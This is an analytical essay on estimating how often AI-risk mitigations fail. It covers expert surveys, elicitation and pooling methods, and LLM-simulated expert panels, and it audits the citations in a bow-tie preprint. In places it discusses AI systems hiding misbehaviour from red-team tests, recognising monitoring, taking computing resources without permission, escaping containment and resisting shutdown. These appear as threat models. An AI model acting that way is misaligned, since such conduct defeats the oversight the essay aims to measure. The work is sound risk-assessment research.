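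The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but fell to 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. One required the most advanced models to stay proprietary, so nobody outside the company could download them, and to have protection against "jailbreaks" (attempts to bypass a model's safety rules). The other required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

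Dividing the risk with the safeguards by the risk without them gives an implied failure fraction:

0.4 ÷ 1.25 = 0.32

On this reading, the package fails to prevent about a third of epidemics. But the 1.25% includes the 0.3% that experts expected in the first place. If the register's threat is an epidemic that happens only because of AI, the assessor should subtract that starting risk from both figures:

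(0.4 − 0.3) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) = 0.1 ÷ 0.95 = 0.11

The same three answers therefore imply a failure probability of 0.32 or 0.11, depending on how she defines the threat. The subtraction also assumes that the safeguards leave the original 0.3% unchanged, which is doubtful because screening DNA orders would also obstruct a terrorist who never used AI. If the safeguards cut the original risk to 0.2%, then 0.2 percentage points of AI-related risk remain, and the failure probability is 0.2 ÷ 0.95 = 0.21.

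Each of these fractions rests on medians, and dividing one median by another can misrepresent what the experts believe. Take three imaginary experts:

| Expert | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Failure fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| B | 1.25% | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| C | 5% | 4% | 0.80 |

The median risk is 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, as in the study, so the ratio of the medians is 0.32. But none of the three experts' own ratios is near 0.32, and two of them think most of the risk would remain. An assessor who can get the individual answers should calculate each expert's ratio before looking for a typical value.

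The 0.4% applies to both safeguards together. She could split the 0.32 by taking its square root and entering 0.57 for each, but this would assume that the two are equally good and fail independently. The forecast also assumes adoption, so she has to enter a higher figure if adoption is in doubt, as with the preprint's limits on computing power. If adoption has an even chance, the figure is 0.66.

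The experts may also have been thinking about more than the safeguards. A government that makes DNA screening compulsory probably takes other measures against biological threats, such as watching for outbreaks. An expert asked to imagine a world with compulsory screening may have lowered her forecast partly because she assumed those measures too, in which case screening accounts for only some of the reduction.

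Part of the study was out of date by the time it came out. Most participants thought AI would not match a leading team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems until after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The median expert had said that such a result would raise the annual risk to 1.5%, so an assessor who copied the 0.3% into her register as today's risk would be ignoring the same expert's estimate for a capability that AI already had.

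### Forecasts of harm in general

Many of the most quotable survey figures do not concern any mitigation. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same groups repeatedly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports one wave, in which the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%.

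Like Ord's estimate of existential risk, this kind of forecast presumably already accounts for the precautions forecasters expect people to take, so it can't serve as a base probability.

The probability depends on the period as well as the event. If such an event happens by 2050, both groups see a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. This suggests a probability of about 0.62 × 0.25 = 0.16 for the next five years, although multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate.

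That 16% is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study, whose experts gave an average probability of 21.5% to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. Their threshold for deaths was also far higher, at one million compared with LEAP's 50. Definitions may explain part of the gap, because the Delphi study also counted intangible harms such as permanent authoritarian rule. Averages are also more sensitive than medians to a few very high answers. Still, an assessor could find support for very different base probabilities by choosing between these two surveys, which were published in the same month.

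LEAP also compares futures, but they differ in the speed of AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The forecasters were told how fast AI had progressed by 2030. They were not asked whether any policy could bring about that speed, and progress might be slow for reasons unrelated to policy. Dividing 2% by 10% therefore does not give a failure probability of 0.2 for a policy to slow AI down.

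Small changes in wording can affect the results as much as the choice of survey. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% among those asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this outcome, and 10% among those asked how likely it was to result from humans being unable to control future advanced AI systems.

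Taken together, these answers are incoherent. Losing control of advanced AI is one of several ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from all of them combined. Each researcher saw only one version, so individual researchers did not necessarily contradict themselves. The wording that mentions a loss of control may have drawn higher answers because it brings a vivid story to mind. Adding a 100-year limit to the first version should lower the probability, if it changes anything, but the median stayed at 5%.

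The doubling probably exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The averages for the two versions were 16.2% and 19.4%, a much smaller relative difference. But an assessor who uses a median as her base probability will still double the residual risk in that row if she chooses the version with the 10% median over the one with the 5% median, even if the mitigations stay the same.

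Wording had an even larger effect on when the researchers expected advanced AI. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable until 2116. The preprint's base probability for runaway self-improvement draws partly on such answers, so it may depend heavily on which question its authors had in mind.

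### Who was asked and who replied

A survey's results depend on whom the researchers invite and who chooses to answer. Uuk and colleagues approached 303 experts and received 76 complete replies, or 25%. People from industry made up 17.2% of those approached but only 7.9% of those who replied, which is about six people. They are the most likely to know how well filters and audits work in practice, so having so few of them is a bigger problem for a register than the low response rate alone would indicate. The survey also asked all 76 about all four kinds of risk, so a specialist in discrimination could rate measures against biological weapons or choose "I don't know".

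The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of about 15%. For the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues could track replies to 826 invitations, and 163 of the people invited (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Letting experts rate only the risks they knew about avoided some uninformed answers, but Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

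All this can make the answers too optimistic as well as too gloomy. Someone who works on AI safety because she fears the technology may overestimate the chance of a threat. If she has also spent years campaigning for audits, she may overestimate how often audits work. In a register, the first error raises the estimated residual risk and the second lowers it, and they may not cancel out.

Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee skill in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions about a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. One trial isn't enough to show which group would be better at judging a safeguard, but it is a reason to consult both.

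### Disagreement between experts and each expert's own doubt

Suppose five experts all put a filter's failure probability at 0.50, but each is very unsure and says it could easily be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80. Five other experts give 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and each is certain of their figure. Both groups have a median of 0.50, but only the second group's answers are spread out. An assessor who looked only at the spread would wrongly conclude that the first group knew the filter's failure rate precisely.

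Published intervals often measure neither of these things. The Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which describes how much the panel's average might have differed if the researchers had drawn a different set of similar experts. Quadrupling the panel would roughly halve the interval's width, even if the new members knew nothing the old ones didn't.

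The experts disagreed far more than that interval suggests. About 120 of them claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If around 100 of those answered in the final round, the interval implies that individual answers varied with a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe. An assessor who entered 16.9% and 26.4% as her lowest and highest values would therefore exclude many of the experts' views.

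Agreement can also grow during a study. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk converged on a much narrower range after they saw the results of the laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. They may have learned from the trial or moved towards the group, and the narrower range alone doesn't show which. An assessor needs each expert's own range and best estimate before deciding how to pool the answers.

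| What the researchers asked | Permitted use in a register | Tempting misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that this measure would effectively reduce the risk? (Uuk and colleagues) | Choosing which mitigations to consider; finding ways in which they could fail | Turning 60% agreement into a failure probability of 0.40 |
| Is this measure technically feasible? (Uuk and colleagues) | Spotting measures that may not be ready to use | Treating 98% feasibility as a 2% chance of failure |
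| How severe will the harm be with and without pragmatic mitigations? (Saeri and colleagues) | Questioning the total effect claimed for a group of mitigations | Giving the reduction to one named mitigation |
| How likely is an epidemic with and without these safeguards? (Forecasting Research Institute) | A first estimate for the whole package, if the threat and conditions match | Using the ratio for one safeguard, or assuming that everyone will adopt the package |
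| How likely is a major AI-driven harm event by 2050? (Forecasting Research Institute) | Comparison with the register's final result, if the event and period match | Using it as a base probability before any mitigation |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment? (AI Impacts) | Showing how opinion varies with the wording | Using the median as the failure probability of a safety technique |

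## Eliciting failure probabilities and pooling them

If no survey has covered a mitigation in her register, an assessor can ask experts herself. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* describes elicitation as a way to obtain well-considered judgements about something uncertain from people who work on it, often as probability distributions. Elicitation takes more effort than a survey because each expert first studies the evidence, then gives a number with a range and reasons.

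Morgan warns against using elicitation as an easy substitute for research, and says people should use it only when they can't learn enough from the best available research to decide in time. A company that can run 10,000 test attacks on its filter should do so before asking anyone to guess how often the filter fails. Experts can then help with questions the tests leave open, such as whether real attackers will be more skilled than the testers.

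### Choosing the experts

Two expert panels can give very different answers to the same question. In an early study by the research organisation SaferAI, two groups of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely attackers would be to develop working malware with help from AI models of varying ability. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared the groups' estimates and found that they differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, a gap that SaferAI could not have seen with only one group.

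*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing people who know the subject over people trained in probability and statistics. But the superforecasters' success in predicting the laboratory trial suggests that skill with probabilities still matters. In SaferAI's later work, cybersecurity experts gave the estimates and superforecasters questioned their reasoning.

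For a filter on harmful requests, the assessor might invite someone who has built such filters, someone who has broken them, and someone who knows how the company responds to alarms. She should record which of them have a stake in the answer. The engineer who built the filter probably knows the most about its weaknesses, but he has a reason to play them down.

### An elicitation session

Morgan and Henrion's 1990 book has one chapter on how people judge uncertainty and another on how an interviewer can elicit those judgements. Such an interview might go as follows for an entry discussed earlier, the chance that a company approves an AI model for release even though the model takes computing resources without permission in a separate team's trial.

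The interviewer meets each expert alone, so that nobody hears a colleague's figure before forming their own. He reads out the definition, hands over the results of past tests, and asks whether the entry leaves anything out. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* points out that experts can also comment on a model's boundaries, structure and assumptions. Here the expert might object that the entry combines two failures: the testers may miss the behaviour, or they may report it and the safety chief approve the model anyway.

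The interviewer can ask about each failure separately. If the expert thinks that the testers miss the behaviour 35% of the time and that the chief ignores 15% of the reports she receives, these estimates imply that the company approves the model with probability 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.15 ≈ 0.45.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) discusses the benefits and drawbacks of breaking a question down like this. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and the answers show which step contributes most to the risk. But a detailed breakdown always omits some routes to failure that an expert's overall judgement might have covered. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for each step, so their combined answers don't describe a coherent scenario. SaferAI therefore splits a step until an expert can estimate it, but leaves it whole if choosing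 the parts would add more error than splitting removes.

The interviewer then asks about the whole entry: "Out of 100 models that take resources in the trial, how many would the company approve?" This wording follows the health-care guidance, which recommends asking about quantities an expert might observe directly.

The interviewer asks for the lowest and highest plausible numbers before the best guess, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it when setting limits, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the expert answers 20 and 60. The interviewer then asks her to imagine learning in 2028 that the company had approved 80, and to explain how that could have happened. She suggests that the models might have recognised the red team's tests and behaved well, or that a competitor's launch might have pressured the safety chief, and she raises her upper limit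 to 75. They repeat the exercise for the lower limit. She imagines a new tool that makes the behaviour easy to spot, and lowers the limit to 15.

She gives her best guess, 40, only after this, and says she is 80% confident that the true number lies between 15 and 75. But her answers about the two steps imply 45. The interviewer points out the mismatch and asks which number she trusts more. She realises that she forgot the safety chief when she answered the overall question, and settles on 45.

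The interviewer writes down the range, both best guesses, the reasons for the change and the evidence she used. If the company later replaces its safety chief, the assessor can see that the 15% should be reviewed but the 35% may not need to be.

Some assessors save time by drafting the probabilities themselves and asking an expert to correct them, which risks anchoring the expert on the draft. Murray and colleagues tested this by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but a test with one reviewer and three planted errors can't show how large an error must be for a reviewer to catch it.

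### How often the truth falls outside the range

Interviewers are this careful with the limits because people usually set them too close together. If someone gives ranges that she believes are 98% likely to contain the truth, about 2% of the true values should fall outside them. Studies that Morgan and Henrion's book draws on typically find 20% to 45% outside. Ranges meant to contain the truth half the time miss it in 55% to 75% of cases.

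The surprise index is the share of true values that fall outside such wide ranges. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) applied the idea to physicists, who report an uncertainty with every measurement of quantities such as the speed of light. They counted how often a newer and more precise result lay more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from an older one. If the reported uncertainties were right and errors followed a bell curve, this would happen about 2% of the time. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors, much as people do in psychological experiments on overconfidence.

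*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), a much larger study, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. For physical constants, 22% of the differences between two measurements were more than twice their combined standard uncertainty, while a bell curve predicts 4.6%. Differences of more than three times the uncertainty made up 14%, while a bell curve predicts 0.27%. It follows that between 14% and 22% of the differences exceed the mark of 2.3 times the uncertainty, at least seven times the expected share. Because Bailey compared measurements with each other, the results show that some stated uncertainties were too small, but not which measurement was wrong.

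Someone estimating how often a global limit on computing power would fail lacks physicists' instruments and repeated measurements, so there is little reason to expect her range to be more reliable than theirs. Yet the bow-tie preprint extends every barrier's range only 0.10 on either side of the most likely value.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

An assessor who has questioned several experts must decide whether to let them influence one another and whether to weight some experts' answers more heavily than others'.

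The Delphi method, which the MIT survey of AI risks used, lets experts influence one another only through anonymous answers and reasons. This helps stop a senior colleague from dominating but can still alert experts to evidence they have missed. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz.

The answers tend to move closer together between rounds, as they did in the study of biological risk. Lorenz and Fritz found that the spread of answers from a panel of human experts fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55 on their scale. Closer answers aren't necessarily more accurate, so an assessor should keep the first-round answers.

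The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi study. Experts first answer alone. They then discuss their estimates openly, usually with a facilitator, and answer again in private. The organiser combines the second set of answers. The discussion is for clearing up misunderstandings and sharing evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. For each quantity, they give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people find it hard to produce an interval for a set confidence level, such as 90%.

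Group discussion can make experts more consistent but less certain, as *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* found in a study of risks to New Zealand bays. This may be the better outcome for a register, since the experts come to understand the question in the same way while also recognising how little they know.

Roger Cooke's "classical model" instead weights experts by their performance on test questions. The experts don't know the answers, but the organiser does, or soon will. For each question, an expert gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If these are accurate, about one of 20 true answers should fall below her 5th percentile, nine between her 5th and 50th, nine between her 50th and 95th, and one above her 95th. An expert with six of the 20 true answers below her range and six above it would get an accuracy score close to zero.

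Scoring accuracy alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how narrow the ranges are and multiplies the two scores. Suppose Anna scores 0.40 for accuracy and 1.0 for narrowness, while Ben scores 0.01 and 2.0. Their products are 0.40 and 0.02, so Anna gets 95% of the weight and Ben gets 5%. Ben gave narrower ranges, but the true values fell outside them too often. An expert whose accuracy score falls below a chosen cutoff gets no weight.

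Performance weighting is the only one of the three methods that checks the experts against known answers. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke compared it with equal weighting in 33 professional studies carried out after 2006, using test questions they had held back from the scoring. Performance weighting did better overall in 26 of the studies, but its advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting was somewhat more accurate statistically. The choice sometimes makes little difference. In an elicitation on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, for example, the two weightings gave similar medians for 2050 under high warming.

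Good test questions about AI are hard to find. An assessor could ask what share of 1,000 attacks got past a certain filter in an unpublished test, or how the next model will score on a safety evaluation. AI develops so quickly that she may learn the second answer within months. But some of her experts may have worked on the filter test or heard the result. More importantly, someone who predicts filter tests well may know little about whether governments would enforce a treaty, or whether an alignment technique would keep working on a system far more capable than today's. Many of the preprint's barriers don't exist yet, so the questions with known answers can't cover them.

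Other fields also have little evidence for choosing between these methods. The health-care guidance found that nearly every choice an organiser has to make lacks empirical support. With few good test questions, an assessor of AI risks can reasonably use the IDEA procedure with equal weights. If she finds suitable questions, she can report the performance-weighted result next to the equally weighted one.

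### Pooling the answers

Suppose five experts put a mitigation's failure probability at 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The simplest way to pool them is to take the median, 0.30. Another is the mean, or more generally a weighted average called the linear pool:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the first expert's probability, w₁ is her weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights of 0.2, the result is 0.39.

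A third way works with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so 0.90 becomes 9 and 0.10 becomes 0.11. The assessor multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

p = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

For the five experts, the pooled odds are 0.51, which gives a probability of 0.34.

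Extreme answers affect the three formulas differently. If the most optimistic expert changes her estimate from 0.05 to 0.005, the median stays at 0.30 and the mean falls only to 0.38, but the pooled odds now give 0.24. An expert who answers exactly zero makes the pooled odds zero, whatever the other experts answer.

The best formula depends on why the assessor thinks the experts disagree. If she thinks one expert is right but has no idea which, the mean is the correct probability. Pooled odds make more sense if all five are making the same judgement with some random error. The median limits the effect of a careless or eccentric answer, but it also limits the effect of a lone expert who has noticed a fatal flaw.

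Sometimes the assessor shouldn't pool the estimates at all, and Morgan treats when to combine experts as one of the key issues in elicitation. The two pessimists may expect AI systems to learn to recognise when someone is monitoring them, while the two optimists may not. In that case the pooled figure of 0.39 represents nobody's view, and she would do better to report both positions and ask the company to test whether its models can recognise monitoring.

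### Why the order matters

A register often needs the probability that two mitigations both fail. Suppose each of the five experts gives the second mitigation the same failure probability as the first and treats the two failures as independent. Each expert's probability that both fail is then the square of her original answer.

| Expert | Each mitigation fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
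| B | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Mean | 0.39 | 0.25 |

If the assessor averages the answers for each mitigation and then multiplies the averages, she gets 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.15. If she multiplies each expert's answers first and then averages the products, she gets 0.25. The second result is two-thirds higher, although both calculations use the same answers and assume independence.

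The results differ because the experts who distrust the first mitigation also distrust the second. If E is right about one, she is probably right about the other, and both are likely to fail. Averaging before multiplying treats the experts' views on the two mitigations as unrelated, as if E could be right about the first while A was right about the second. The average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance (here 0.10), which measures how much the two sets of answers rise and fall together.

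The covariance can also be negative. If the experts hold opposite views of the two mitigations, so that A gives 0.05 to the first and 0.90 to the second, B gives 0.10 and 0.60, and so on, the average product is only 0.06. Each mitigation still has a mean failure probability of 0.39, so an assessor who kept only the means could not tell whether the average product was 0.06 or 0.25.

The order of pooling and multiplying affects other pooling formulas differently. With the matching views in the table, the median is 0.09 in either order because C stays in the middle. Pooling the odds gives 0.11 if the assessor pools first and 0.08 if she multiplies first, so the order has a smaller effect, in the opposite direction.

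If she uses the mean, she should normally multiply each expert's probabilities before averaging across experts, because each expert's answers belong together. This means she has to keep every expert's answers to every question. In a simulation, she can draw one expert at random for each run and take all the inputs from that person. SaferAI does this in its work on cyber attacks. A later section covers dependent estimates more generally.

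### SaferAI's study of AI-enabled cyber attacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage it causes. They split each attempt into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and asked for the probability that each step succeeds given that the previous one did.

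An attacker succeeds at a step when the victim's defences against that step fail, so these probabilities can be read as failure probabilities for the victim's defences. They don't measure how well an AI company's own safeguards work, because the study assumes that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download.

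For one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, the researchers used human experts. They approached 43 and recruited nine. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, making private estimates before and after a workshop. For each question, the researchers described a task from a published test of AI hacking skills and asked the experts to suppose that it was the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve. The experts then estimated how a criminal group with that model would fare at one part of the attack. With ten quantities, five tasks and four numbers per estimate, an expert could have to give up to 200 numbers in each round. To reduce this load, the researchers skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

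The experts agreed more about probabilities than about numbers of attackers or amounts of damage, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 1. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people who know they are outliers arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Some experts therefore seem to have judged their own uncertainty poorly, although an outlier with a narrow range may be right.

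Some answers appeared to be mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the supplied estimate for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. An organiser who reads the experts' written reasons between rounds can ask whether such answers are deliberate.

When Murray and colleagues combined the answers, the average total risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very high estimates strongly influenced it. They describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

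### Language models as simulated experts

The other eight scenarios required thousands more estimates, so the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked all its estimates for implausible values.

They tested this approach on the ransomware scenario, which had human answers for comparison. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the quantities together compounds these differences, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the humans' did. For some quantities, the simulated estimates implied that a more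 capable AI would help attackers less, even though the prompt described it as able to do everything the weaker one could.

Agreement with people is a limited test, because the people may be wrong. Lorenz and Fritz therefore also asked panels of simulated experts to estimate known numbers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels lost most of their accuracy, so they had been using what they knew about the agents.

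The panels' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. The test was easier than most questions in a risk register, since the panels could see how similar agents had scored. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had done better than every agent on the list. Estimating failure probabilities for future safeguards requires the same kind of extrapolation, and nobody has a list of similar safeguards with known failure rates.

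Five simulated experts also provide much less variety than five people. When Lorenz and Fritz gave the same language model different expert roles, its first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 after the panel had seen a summary of its own answers. Giving the same role to different language models produced a difference of 4.8 points, which hardly shrank. To judge how uncertain the estimates are, an assessor should therefore compare first-round estimates from different language models, because close agreement among one model's roles after discussion is little evidence that the estimates are accurate.

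Simulated panels are more useful for finding faults in the questions. In a rerun of SaferAI's ransomware study, both panels gave strangely low figures for the ransom from a successful attack. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the $550,000, but the panels' written reasoning showed that four of the five simulated experts in each had started from 30% of it, or $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Finding such an ambiguity after a human study would mean asking the experts to start again, so it makes sense to try a questionnaire on a language model first.

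Until human experts are available, an assessor can use a simulated panel to produce provisional failure probabilities, labelled as such. Barriers against deceptive AI need particular caution, because the assessor would be asking a language model how well people can detect deception by systems like itself.

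## Tracing each percentage to its source

A panel of experts can take months to organise, so many assessors take their percentages from published reports instead. The bow-tie preprint does this, and its source notes let anyone look for the figures in the cited works. Some of the percentages describe a different event from the one in the register, and others do not appear in the cited document.

### What the notes claim

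The appendix has 42 scored rows: six threats, 30 barriers and six consequences. In 15 of them, the authors write that there is "no direct quote" for a figure and that they inferred it. Such an inference can take several steps. Their note on containment, which means running an AI system in a sealed-off computing environment, starts from role-playing games in which the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI system and tried to talk another person, playing its guard, into letting him out. He succeeded, according to the note, "on many - but not all - occasions". The authors treat this as frequent escapes, which they translate into a medium-high chance of failure and then into 50% to 70%. Because the note gives each step, a reader can dispute any of them, including the use of a conversation between two people as evidence about sealed-off software.

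Other notes are harder to judge. For 15 barriers, the authors credit a source with a percentage for how often the barrier works or fails. In all 15, that percentage, or the midpoint if they credit the source with a range, equals the most likely value in the failure column. Five of these notes also contain the words "no direct quote", but about another figure in the note.

In 11 of the 15 rows, the credited percentage is a success rate, which the authors should have subtracted from 1 to get a failure rate. In six of those rows the figure is 50%, or a range centred on it, so subtracting would change nothing. In the other five, the two numbers match only because the authors entered the success rate unchanged. They probably chose many of these values first and attached them to sources afterwards, as the verbal ratings in the notes also suggest. The notes alone can't prove this, so the next step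 is to check the sources.

### Gladstone AI

The preprint's reference for Gladstone AI leads to the 13-page executive summary of *Defense in Depth*, by Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), the firm's action plan for the US government. The preprint's authors credit Gladstone with five figures:

- Red-teaming fails about 40% to 60% of the time against advanced deception.
- Access controls prevent about 45% of proliferation.
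- Decentralised infrastructure reduces cascading failures by about 45%.
- Automated monitoring is about 45% effective against sabotage of resource allocation.
- A survey of experts puts the chance of losing control of superintelligent systems at 10% to 80%.

The summary contains no percentages and doesn't mention red-teaming. Harris and colleagues propose controls on the AI supply chain and a regulator with licensing powers, but they don't estimate how often either would work. They say that conversations with more than two hundred people in government, industry and AI safety informed the plan, but they don't report an expert survey or give any probabilities from those conversations. They describe the degree of risk as highly uncertain.

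Gladstone's full action plan is much longer than the summary, so checking the summary can't rule out that the plan contains some of the five figures. The preprint's authors may have used the full plan, since they mention seven weaponisation scenarios that the summary doesn't list. If so, they should have cited it with page numbers. Until someone finds the 10% to 80% range in a source, nobody should use it as a benchmark, including as evidence that the preprint's own interval is too narrow, and any criticism of that interval has to rest on how the authors produced it.

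The notes reproduce the summary's proposal for export controls and its definition of loss of control almost word for word. This shows that the authors consulted the summary, but neither passage includes a number, so neither supports any of the values.

### Two RAND reports under one name

The notes cite "RAND (2025)" for six claims with percentages, including that monitoring detects about 50% of deceptions and that attackers bypass physical controls about 65% of the time. The reference list has only one RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

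Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed that study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). His team looked at whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or the release of powerful greenhouse gases, without considering whether it would try. They concluded that nuclear weapons would most likely leave survivors, but that pathogens and greenhouse gases could be extinction threats if AI overcame major obstacles.

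None of this requires a rate for detecting deception, and neither Vermeer's account nor the long quotations from the report in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) gives one. Vermeer adds that his team doubted the value of forecasts that put a probability on extinction, which makes its report an unlikely source of percentages. The full text could still contain a detection rate, so the attribution is unconfirmed. A page number in the preprint would settle the matter.

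At least one of the notes draws on a different RAND report. In the containment row, the authors credit "RAND (2025)" with a sentence about warning signs in advanced AI models, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. The sentence appears almost word for word on RAND's web page for *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025). That report is missing from the reference list, so a reader who searched the listed report for the sentence could wrongly conclude that the authors had made it up.

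Some of the RAND percentages could also come from this second report, but its summary contains none. Somani and colleagues write there that there is no clear consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control, and that independent evaluators have done little to validate current detection methods. If they are right, nobody has a good basis for claiming that monitoring catches half of all deceptions.

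### Carlsmith's 65%

The claim that power-seeking AI systems resist shutdown about 65% of the time is easier to settle. The preprint credits it to Joseph Carlsmith and uses it in the rows for redundant kill switches, global emergency shutdown protocols, and the threat of subverted shutdown mechanisms.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The table shows where the preprint appears to use each number.

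| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Use in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the value of power | 65% | Base probability of runaway self-improvement |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Base probability of power-seeking |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Base probability of deceptive alignment; failure of corrigibility training and scalable alignment techniques |
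| Some of the systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Possibly the "shutdown resistance" figure |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | None |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Possibly the severity of cascading catastrophes |

Carlsmith uses 65% for two of the steps, and neither is a rate of resistance to shutdown. The fourth step comes closer, but it requires only that some of the systems in use seek power. Someone could be 65% confident of that and still believe that nearly all the others would switch off when told to.

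A kill switch fails only when an AI system succeeds in avoiding shutdown. Even a true rate of resistance would measure only how often systems try, so it would not be the switch's failure probability. Carlsmith treats the step from seeking power to getting it as "non-trivial" and gives a separate probability to humanity losing power altogether.

The authors also credit him with estimates that monitoring detects about 50% of problems, that contingency plans cover about 50% of scenarios, and that stress tests cover about 55%. He is an unlikely source for these figures, because he says near the start of his report that he won't address which interventions could lower the risk or how they compare.

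Some of the Carlsmith notes are accurate. The authors quote his first 65% correctly and give the right page, 11. But for the 40% they cite page 18, which is in a part of the report about power-seeking, long before the closing section on probabilities begins on page 47. In the power-seeking row, they write that there is no direct quote for the 80%, although Carlsmith states it explicitly.

A quotation can be accurate and still not support the value beside it. Carlsmith's first 65% is the chance that certain AI systems become feasible, but the row is about the chance of runaway self-improvement. To get from one to the other, the authors cite AI Impacts' 2023 survey for a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060 and write that this implies roughly 15%, but they show no calculation. The date also seems to come from the wrong survey, because the 2023 forecast reached 50% in 2047 and the 2022 forecast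 reached it in about 2060.

### An argument cited as a measurement

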